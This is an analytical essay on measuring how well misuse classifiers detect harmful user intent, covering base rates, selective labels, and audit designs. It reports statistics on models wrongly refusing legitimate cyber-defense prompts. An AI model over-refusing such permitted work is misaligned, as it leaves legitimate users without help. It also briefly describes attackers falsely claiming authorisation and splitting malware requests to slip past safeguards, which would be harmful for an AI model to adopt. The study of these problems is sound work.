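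Use can also change what a label measures. According to Jacobs and Wallach, school districts in the United States judged teachers by a score based on their pupils' test results, which encouraged them to teach to the test. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their performance in school, the test is a poor measure of ability. Likewise, a stalker can lower a classifier's score by rewording his request, even though his purpose is the same.

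It would help if the names of labels described what the labeller actually judged. The table suggests some.

| Present label | What the labeller had | Plainer name |
|---|---|---|
| Intent description (Ferrao and colleagues) | The prompt | Apparent goal of the request |
| Harmful (Ferrao and colleagues) | The prompt and a list of harm categories | Request judged harmful |
| Dual-use (Yuan and colleagues) | The prompt | Purpose unclear from the text |
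| Malicious (Yuan and colleagues) | The prompt | Harmful purpose stated or implied in the text |

A reviewer who sees a score labeled "malicious intent: 0.9" could easily think there is a 90% chance that the user means harm. "Request judged harmful: 0.9" makes it clearer that the user's purpose is still unknown.

Labels based on readers' judgements could still be a first step towards measuring intent. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and would have had no reason to care about thermometers if the readings had not roughly matched what they felt. People came to trust the thermometer over their hands because it also fitted other facts, such as samples of the same material melting at almost the same reading. A classifier might likewise become a better judge of intent than the people who labelled its training data, but a company would need facts about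 users that don't come from reading their prompts to show that it had.

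## What independent evidence of intent exists?

Independent evidence of intent exists, but no single source covers every kind of user. To establish a detector's criterion validity, a company has to check the detector's results against evidence of what users were trying to do, and that evidence has to come from a source other than the text the detector scored. A second reading of the same prompt therefore doesn't count, even if a stronger model does it.

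The evidence also has to be independent of the classifier's score. If an investigator reviews an account because a classifier scored it 0.9, and sees that score before starting, their judgment may partly repeat it. Psychologists call this criterion contamination.

### Where the evidence could come from

Sometimes a person's situation makes their purpose clear. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to use leading American models to respond, but found that their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to The Stack. The team analysed more than 17,000 logs with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own machines (Fortune, 2026). The team's purpose isn't in doubt, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often safeguards block people in that position.

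Companies that vet security professionals could use those professionals' accounts to estimate a classifier's false-positive rate, because a flag on one of them is probably wrong. The estimate might not hold for students and hobbyists, who are less likely to apply for vetting or to pass it. Vetting also confirms a person's job but not their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal hacker who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws. Someone other than the vetted person may also be using the account. In another case in that report, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to target other organisations.

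Users sometimes reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions people in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A remark like this in one conversation is good evidence about what the same person wanted in another. Most scammers are presumably more careful, so a sample of those who admit it would overrepresent careless ones. A company could also survey users anonymously about why they asked something, but a stalker has little reason to answer truthfully.

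A criminal conviction requires the most proof and covers the fewest people, because somebody has to notice the crime and report it, the police have to find the culprit, and prosecutors have to bring a case, which can take years. Convictions also aren't always independent of the text a classifier would read. Online chats were central to the case against Gilberto Valle, and a judge later overturned his conspiracy conviction.

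That leaves the investigations that AI companies carry out themselves, which provide most of the public evidence about malicious users.

### A competition full of defenders

The best test with users of known purpose comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams from American colleges defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that the defenders wrote and how often three models refused them. None of the students was trying to harm anyone, so any refusal based on suspicion of the user was a mistake.

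| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---:|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The attack vocabulary was 11 words, such as "exploit" and "payload". Claims of authorisation included "blue team", the usual name for defenders. Refusal rates also ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 10.2%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure but none about analysing logs.

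Surprisingly, saying "I'm allowed to do this" makes a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely. To test whether the claims themselves were responsible, they had them removed from the prompts, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but the rewriting sometimes changed more than the claim. In their example, a tool "to train our cyber athletes" became one to "enhance our skills".

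The comparison of vocabulary is weaker. Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without attack words as semantically equivalent, but the two groups contain different requests, and those that mention an exploit may ask for riskier things. The groups also differ greatly in size. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained attack words, and that these accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about 10 prompts.

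So most refusals had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues trained software to predict refusals from the attack words and authorisation claims alone, and it scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Software that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful requests in general, as defenders' prompts often do.

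Simple keyword matching also determined which prompts counted as claiming authorisation, so any prompt containing "our network" counted. A similar method identified refusals, partly by looking for the phrase "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could contain. This may have inflated the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software had counted 100 as refusals, and the researchers counted 70. They agreed with the software on 160, so 35 of its 100 refusals were not refusals, and it missed 5 among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the software counted refusals in half of this sample and in only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample was probably not typical. If the same error rates applied to the full set, 189 of the 291 counted refusals would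 be real, and the software would have missed about 105 among the other 2,099 responses. The total would be 294, almost exactly the number it reported, because there are so many more unflagged responses that a 5% error rate among them offsets a 35% error rate among the flagged ones.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The study measured the models' refusals, not flags from a separate misuse classifier, and a refusal may reflect the danger of the answer rather than an inference about the user's intent.

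Its most important limit is that it includes no malicious users, so it can only measure false positives. If the models also refused 12.2% of malicious users, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would provide no evidence of intent. If they refused 90%, the ratio would be about 7. Adding prompts from the competition's professional attackers would not show how often the models refuse malicious users, because those attackers had permission to attack and meant no harm either.

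Newer benchmarks cover more models but have no real users whose purpose anyone could check. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biology prompts in matched sets of three that keep the task the same but change its target, for example from a protein that a drug might act on to one from a dangerous microbe. The comparison measures how models react to a risky subject. In the benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues, a language model checks whether each generated prompt reads as benign, dual-use or malicious, and the researchers discard sets that still fail after revision. The dataset's "intent" labels are therefore judgements about the text, the same kind of judgement that independent evidence is needed to check.

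### Attackers who left their logs behind

A few sets of prompts from real attackers have become available because the attackers were careless. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a man who copied his AI agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found them and gave the files to researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The man had breached at least 14 companies, so his harmful intent is clear, yet the agents raised only ten policy violations across all those sessions.

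He often said that he was doing authorised security testing. Cisco Talos, a security research group that has collected prompt logs from many malicious users, found that such claims were common and often worked. Honest defenders also make this claim. It appeared in about 6% of the competition prompts, and calculating the claim's likelihood ratio would require the same percentage for attackers doing comparable work.

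The two sources don't support a single estimate, because they involve different models and a session can contain many prompts. Ten violations in 1,000 sessions is about 1%, while the older models refused 12.2% of the defenders' prompts, but this difference doesn't show that a block is evidence of innocence. The logs also include only attackers who failed to hide their tracks, and a more careful attacker might write quite differently.

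### What threat reports can confirm

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of malicious users they have banned. The best cases include evidence from outside the chatbot that would be incriminating even without the prompts. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a group of users developing malware had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. In another case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address that was used to open a ChatGPT account.

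Outside evidence matters because the prompts often look ordinary. OpenAI writes that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a grey zone, with requests to translate text, modify code or build a website. After the model refused their direct requests, the malware developers mostly asked for components that were not malicious in themselves. OpenAI could not verify what they did with the code elsewhere.

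Covert propaganda is easier to confirm than most misuse because propagandists have to publish it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that investigators matched text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X, and found a network of connected accounts that X appeared to have suspended independently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham think tank with plagiarised research on its website. Someone who uses a chatbot to spy on an ex-partner leaves no comparable public evidence, so a collection of confirmed cases will include far more propagandists than stalkers.

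In other cases, nearly all the evidence comes from what the users typed. One scam network's messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Although the messages aren't independent evidence of intent, they are still strong evidence, since people rarely write daily reports on how much money they hope to take from each victim unless they are running a scam.

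In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

This score can't validate Anthropic's classifiers because it includes their output. It also includes how clear the user's intent seemed to be. Guru and colleagues checked for circularity in another part of the score by removing technical sophistication, which Claude had graded from prompts and tool use. The ranking of accounts barely changed, but that test still included the classifier scores.

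The 832 accounts are also a subset of those banned, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their methods. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. That figure is probably too high as an estimate of sensitivity, the share of all malicious users who would be identified by malware requests, because asking for malware is one of the things that gets an account banned. There is also no comparison group of security researchers, some of whom write malware to test defences. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

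Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers. If the classifiers get better at finding users who resemble those behind the 832 banned accounts, the next set of banned accounts may resemble the first even more, regardless of what other malicious users are doing.

Even a very low count of misuse cases is hard to interpret. In its September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. In that case, someone copied a model's abilities without permission. The safeguards on those models may well have kept attackers away, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it found, and Fable 5 had been available only since June. Anthropic also says that it chose the cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical.

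Threat reports can show that some detected users meant harm, sometimes with evidence that would convince a sceptic. Readers can't use them to calculate sensitivity, which requires knowing how many malicious users the company missed, or a false-positive rate, which requires knowing how many harmless users it flagged.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so software trained on the records can learn outcomes only for the people judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields where it occurs. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute heart disease,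 explains that it biases estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing.

The earlier hypothetical classifier shows how large the distortion can be. It flagged 125 of 1,000 conversations. Of those 125, 80 were harmful, and it missed 20 harmful ones among the other 875. If the company investigates every flagged conversation and 1 in 20 of the others, and its investigations are always right, it will find all 80 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and, on average, 1 of the 20 among the rest.

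| | Among investigated conversations | Among all conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80 of 81 (99%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 45 of 88 (51%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

Both figures in the first column are badly wrong, although nobody misjudged any conversation. If the company picked the unflagged conversations at random, it can correct the figures by counting each unflagged conversation 20 times. With so few cases, the corrected figures are very sensitive to small changes. Finding 3 harmful unflagged conversations instead of 1 would reduce the estimated sensitivity to 57%.

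Without random selection, the correction may be impossible. An investigator might examine an account because of a tip or a hunch that nobody recorded, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that bias remains when decisions depended on such information. Even complete records don't always help, because past decisions can leave no recorded outcomes for some kinds of cases, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). If a company has never investigated an unflagged account that discussed only recipes, for example, it has no results from such accounts to weight more heavily.

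Acting on a flag can also make intent harder to establish, because it can change what happens next. If a company bans a man who seems to be stalking his ex-partner and he never goes near her, his later behaviour can't show whether he was harmless or the ban stopped him. A refusal doesn't always prevent harm, though. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

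Doctors face the same problem when a treatment decision makes it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain, and experts' judgements of what would have happened for the rest. A company could do the same with its users, as long as it reported the two groups separately, because an expert's judgement about a banned user is useful but still a guess.

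### A validation study that a company could run

Fraud would be a sensible place to start, because victims complain, banks keep records and phishing sites can be traced. Before looking at any outcomes, the company would fix the classifier version, the threshold and the definition of a harmful user. It would then record the new classifier's scores for several months without acting on them, so that the scores would not influence the outcomes. Existing safeguards would still operate, and staff would still step in if they saw an imminent danger.

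To draw the sample, the company would divide all accounts active in a given month into four groups: those the classifier flagged, those just below the threshold, other accounts that discussed payments or passwords, and everyone else. It would choose accounts at random within each group and record each account's chance of selection, so that it could estimate figures for all users.

In a blinded outcome review, one team would collect evidence from outside the conversations for each account, such as complaints from victims, links to known phishing addresses, suspensions by other companies, or an employer's confirmation that it had commissioned a security test. The team would remove any sign of the classifier's score or of a ban. Two reviewers who had never seen the prompts would then independently classify the user as harmful, legitimate or unresolved. They would not classify a user as legitimate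 just because nobody had complained, since many victims never do.

Auditing unflagged accounts would be expensive because even a large random sample can miss rare harmful users. If 1 unflagged account in 10,000 belongs to a harmful user, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the audit found none, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 missed users on a service with 100 million unflagged accounts. Sampling more accounts from riskier groups would make the search more efficient.

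Outside tips are another way to check a classifier. Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds suspicious activity through intelligence partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools. If partners reported 50 accounts that later proved malicious and the classifier had already flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity for accounts of that kind would be about 60%. Its sensitivity might be lower for people the partners never notice.

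Privacy is a serious objection to the audit, which would involve investigating thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Asking for their consent would help them but ruin the sample, since fraudsters would decline. As a compromise, an outside body could match account details against fraud records and return only totals, but this would miss users whose crimes left no record.

Both kinds of error also matter to anyone who uses the flags for research. Imagine that flagged users attract more fraud complaints than unflagged ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a formula for how far errors in a label shrink such a difference:

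measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of flagged cases that are harmless − share of unflagged cases that are harmful)

For the hypothetical classifier, the multiplier is 1 − 0.36 − 0.02, or about 0.62. This simple formula holds only if misclassified users are otherwise similar to other users with the same intent. Fraudsters who escape detection may also be better at avoiding complaints, in which case the formula needs extra terms.

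To let outsiders judge the classifier, the company would need to publish at least these figures:

| Figure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Accounts sampled from each group, and each group's total size | Checking the calculations |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate, with margins of error | Judging the classifier's accuracy |
| Positive predictive value at the threshold in use | Knowing how often a flag is right |
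| Results for each language and type of user | Finding groups whom the classifier misjudges |
| Accounts that staff acted on during the study | Seeing where intervention may have changed the outcome |
| Unresolved accounts, counted first as harmless and then as harmful | Seeing how much remains unknown |

The last row could make a large difference. Out of 400 flagged accounts, reviewers might find 120 harmful and 180 legitimate, and be unable to decide about 100. The positive predictive value would then be between 30% and 55%. A company that left out the unresolved accounts would report 40%, which is correct only if 40% of those accounts are also harmful.

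## How do base rates limit even an accurate classifier?

Suppose a company runs that study and finds that its classifier flags 90% of the users who intend serious harm and only 0.1% of everyone else. The company then applies the classifier to 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom intend serious harm.

| | Intend serious harm | Don't | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
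| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged users mean harm, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. This value is low, even though the flag is very strong evidence, because harmless users outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 900, compared with a little under 4 for scowls as evidence of anger, and it raises the chance that a user means harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112.

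Catching the tenth harmful user would raise the positive predictive value only to 1%. Reducing false positives would help far more. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only 9 of the 999,990 harmless users, a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, or roughly 1/110 of its current rate. A rate that low would also be hard to demonstrate. If the company tested 300,000 harmless users and the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.001%.

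The 0.1% in this example is not a pessimistic assumption. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Anthropic's classifiers after setting each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Earlier warnings

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The classifier above fails this standard because it is right about 99.9% of users, while flagging nobody would be right about 99.999%. Flagging nobody would also miss all 10 dangerous users, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a search for something rare. Meehl and Rosen complained that psychologists almost never reported base rates,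 which made most of their tests difficult or impossible to evaluate.

A test that is more accurate than assuming nobody has a property can become less accurate than that assumption where the property is rarer. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. Where 45% of people had the property, the scale classified 82% of all people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody had it. Where 16% had it, the scale classified about 74% correctly with the same cut-off, compared with 84% for the same assumption.

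*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as the chance that the sign was right. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) tested people on a similar mistake. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The chance that it was green is 41%, but the most common answer was 80%. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the case in front of them.

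Bar-Hillel also describes a legal version of the argument. Violence is rare, so a person detained for predicted violence is more likely than not to be harmless.

In the best-known worked example, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) supposes that 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test. It assumes the test is more accurate than the research gave any reason to expect.

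| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the polygraph classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. The committee judged both options unacceptable for screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It said that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee.

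Computer security has the same problem with alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, 2 of which are intrusions. If software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and 2 real ones. Based on studies of operators in power stations and mills, Axelsson expected most people to stop trusting a device once half its alarms were false. False alarms can therefore also lead people to ignore real intrusions.

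### Adding a second test

The company could run a second test on the 1,009 flagged users. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag, on average, 8.1 of the 9 harmful users and 1 of the 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First test only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
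| Second test, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Second test, same cues | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |

The errors are unlikely to be independent if both tests use the same conversations. Many of the people wrongly flagged by the first test might be crime writers or security students, and whatever made their messages look dangerous will probably affect the second test too. The last row of the table assumes that the second test flags 30% of these people again. Even if it also flagged all 9 harmful users again, fewer than 3% of the remaining flags would be correct.

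Vrieze warns that independent, valid tests are rare, and that the correlation between two tests can differ between people who have a condition and people who don't. The second point matters for Anthropic's newer system, which also has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other.

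This is encouraging, but they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safeguards), so it is mainly evidence that the two stages miss different attacks. When harmful users are rare, it matters more whether the stages raise false alarms about different harmless people. The probe in that comparison was also trained on scores from another of Anthropic's classifiers, so it could have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes.

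A second test would be more independent if it used evidence from outside the conversation, such as an employer's confirmation that it had ordered a security test. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect that combining the polygraph with other kinds of screening would improve lie detection, but found no serious research on such combinations.

### Why benchmark scores don't carry over

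Developers need many harmful prompts to measure sensitivity, so they build benchmarks in which such prompts are common. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the classifier from the opening example would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 1 of the harmless ones. Its positive predictive value would be 99.9% and its F1 score 0.95. Among the million users, the same classifier has an F1 score of 0.02, because F1 depends on positive predictive value, which depends on the proportion of cases that are harmful.

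The same applies to the best model that Ferrao and colleagues trained to describe intent, which had an average F1 of 0.836. Suppose it earned that score on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and that its sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 83.6%. Its false-positive rate would then be 16.4%. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate among the million users, it would flag about 164,000 harmless people and 8 harmful ones, so roughly 1 flag in 20,000 would be correct.

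That estimate is probably much too pessimistic. Benchmarks often contain harmless prompts that developers chose because they look dangerous, while most real users ask about things like recipes and homework, which a classifier will seldom flag. A benchmark can therefore exaggerate a classifier's false-positive rate. It can also exaggerate the classifier's positive predictive value if harmful prompts make up a larger share of the benchmark than of real traffic. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't depend on that share, but they carry over to real use only if the benchmark's prompts resemble what real users write. A company can get a more realistic false-positive rate from its own traffic if it can tell which flags are wrong.

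### Flags in real traffic

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (2025) report rates for three versions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues report rates for the successor.

| System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
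| Prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version | False positives in Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 successor | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged | 0.05% |

The last figure comes from a month of real traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of every million queries, the first stage escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) for closer examination, and the system flagged 500.

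The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% can't be read directly as an improvement, because the two figures come from different samples and thresholds, and only the first is a count of conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that, is harder to jailbreak, and is much cheaper to run.

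The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries the system would refuse, harmful or not. People can easily mistake it for a false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries refused, which is how *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, describes it. The true false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be far lower if many of the flagged queries were harmful.

Neither paper on the classifiers estimates how common harmful requests are, so the positive predictive value is unknown. OpenAI's estimate for harassing outputs can't be used instead because it concerns a different harm. The flag rate still limits the possible results, and this table shows the best possible results at 500 flags per million queries.

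| Harmful queries per million | Highest possible share of flags that are right | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

So if genuine attempts to get help with such weapons are as rare as 10 in a million, at least 98% of the flags don't involve a user making one. Those flags may still correctly identify requests whose answers would be dangerous, which is what these classifiers are designed to do.

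Rates per query also understate how many people a classifier affects. If every harmless query had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. Real flags probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so the share of these users who are ever flagged should be lower than 39%, but those people will be flagged much more often than the average suggests.

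Chemists are likely to be among the users wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues report that the chemical-weapons version of their classifier raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### Common harms and mild responses

A defender of intent detection can object that a base rate of 1 in 100,000 is unfairly low. The share of users who mean harm must vary greatly with the kind of harm, and there are surely more scammers than people trying to make nerve agents. If sensitivity stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the share of flagged users who mean harm rises quickly with the base rate.

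| Share of users who mean this harm | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |

This is a good reply for fraud and spam, where a company may be able to rely on flags that would be nearly useless for finding a would-be mass killer. It also means a company can learn very little from one accuracy figure for "misuse" in general.

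A company can raise the base rate by looking only at people who ask about a risky subject, but the false-positive rate will probably also rise. Suppose 1% of the people asking advanced chemistry questions meant harm, and the classifier flagged 90% of them and 10% of the others. Only about 8% of the flags would be correct, even though the base rate is 1,000 times higher than in the opening example.

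Another reply is that flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* repeats a standard example in which 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of the healthy women, so only about 7.8% of the women who test positive have cancer. Screening can still be worthwhile because a positive result leads to a more accurate test before any surgery. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test.

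*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* looks for a similar compromise in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. A chatbot company could likewise wait after one flag to see whether others follow.

Errors also matter less if the response to a flag is mild, as when Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a weaker model. The tolerable number of errors depends on how much harm each kind does, but closing all 1,009 accounts in the opening example would punish about 111 harmless people for every harmful one.

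Having staff read the flagged accounts first would be much fairer, and 1,009 is a manageable number. With 100 million users and the same rates, they would have about 100,900 accounts to read, of which 900 would belong to people who meant serious harm.

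## Can account histories and human reviewers identify dangerous users?

Staff reviewing those 100,900 flagged accounts could read more than the messages that triggered the classifier. A man's earlier conversations might show that he has spent months on a crime novel, or that he has asked about the same woman's movements every week since she left him. But even a long history contains only what he chose to type there, and he may have typed other relevant messages elsewhere.

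OpenAI described its own process in April 2026. It has four stages:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and any patterns in the account over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
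3. In the few cases that may involve serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up worrying signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can tell whether a message broke the rules by reading it, but to judge whether its writer will hurt someone, they have to make a prediction about a person they haven't met. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

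Reviewers also have to reach a case in time, because better risk criteria can't help prevent an attack if nobody reads the conversation until afterward. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

OpenAI has since announced milder responses that also depend on a user's history. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will respond to warning signs of violence in a user's recent chats by being more careful with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The announcement doesn't define the warning signs, and OpenAI says it is still working out how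 to recognise them reliably.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account instead.

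In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* reports that eight people died and 27 were injured, and that OpenAI contacted the authorities about the account only after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had also used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

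In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a means or a time. Under them, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

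In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. The letter doesn't mention whether anyone had reviewed the accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria. Such a review would have been worthwhile, because changing the criteria wouldn't address dangerous people whose cases remained closed.

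A civil suit alleges that OpenAI knew well in advance that the attacker was planning a mass killing and did nothing about it, according to ASIS International. In that account, no court has tested the allegation yet. The allegation and OpenAI's explanation could both be true, because an attack planned far ahead isn't imminent, and about eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

The emphasis on imminence has a legal basis. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages. One exception applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception is a much better fit for a man who writes that he is loading his gun than for someone who may attack next winter.

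### What the missed case can and can't show

The attack shows that OpenAI's old criteria could miss a mass killer and that banning an account doesn't stop its owner from coming back. The right threshold for a referral depends on how many other people wrote similar things, so the attack doesn't show how low it should be.

Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts that year on roughly the same evidence. If 50 of those users went on to attack someone, OpenAI should clearly have told the police about all 1,000. If only one did, reporting them all would have sent police to 999 people who were never going to attack anyone. Reporters would have covered the Tumbler Ridge attack in either case, and nobody would have written about the 999. So we can't tell from the attack alone which case is closer to the truth, though we might find out by following up a sample of the banned accounts.

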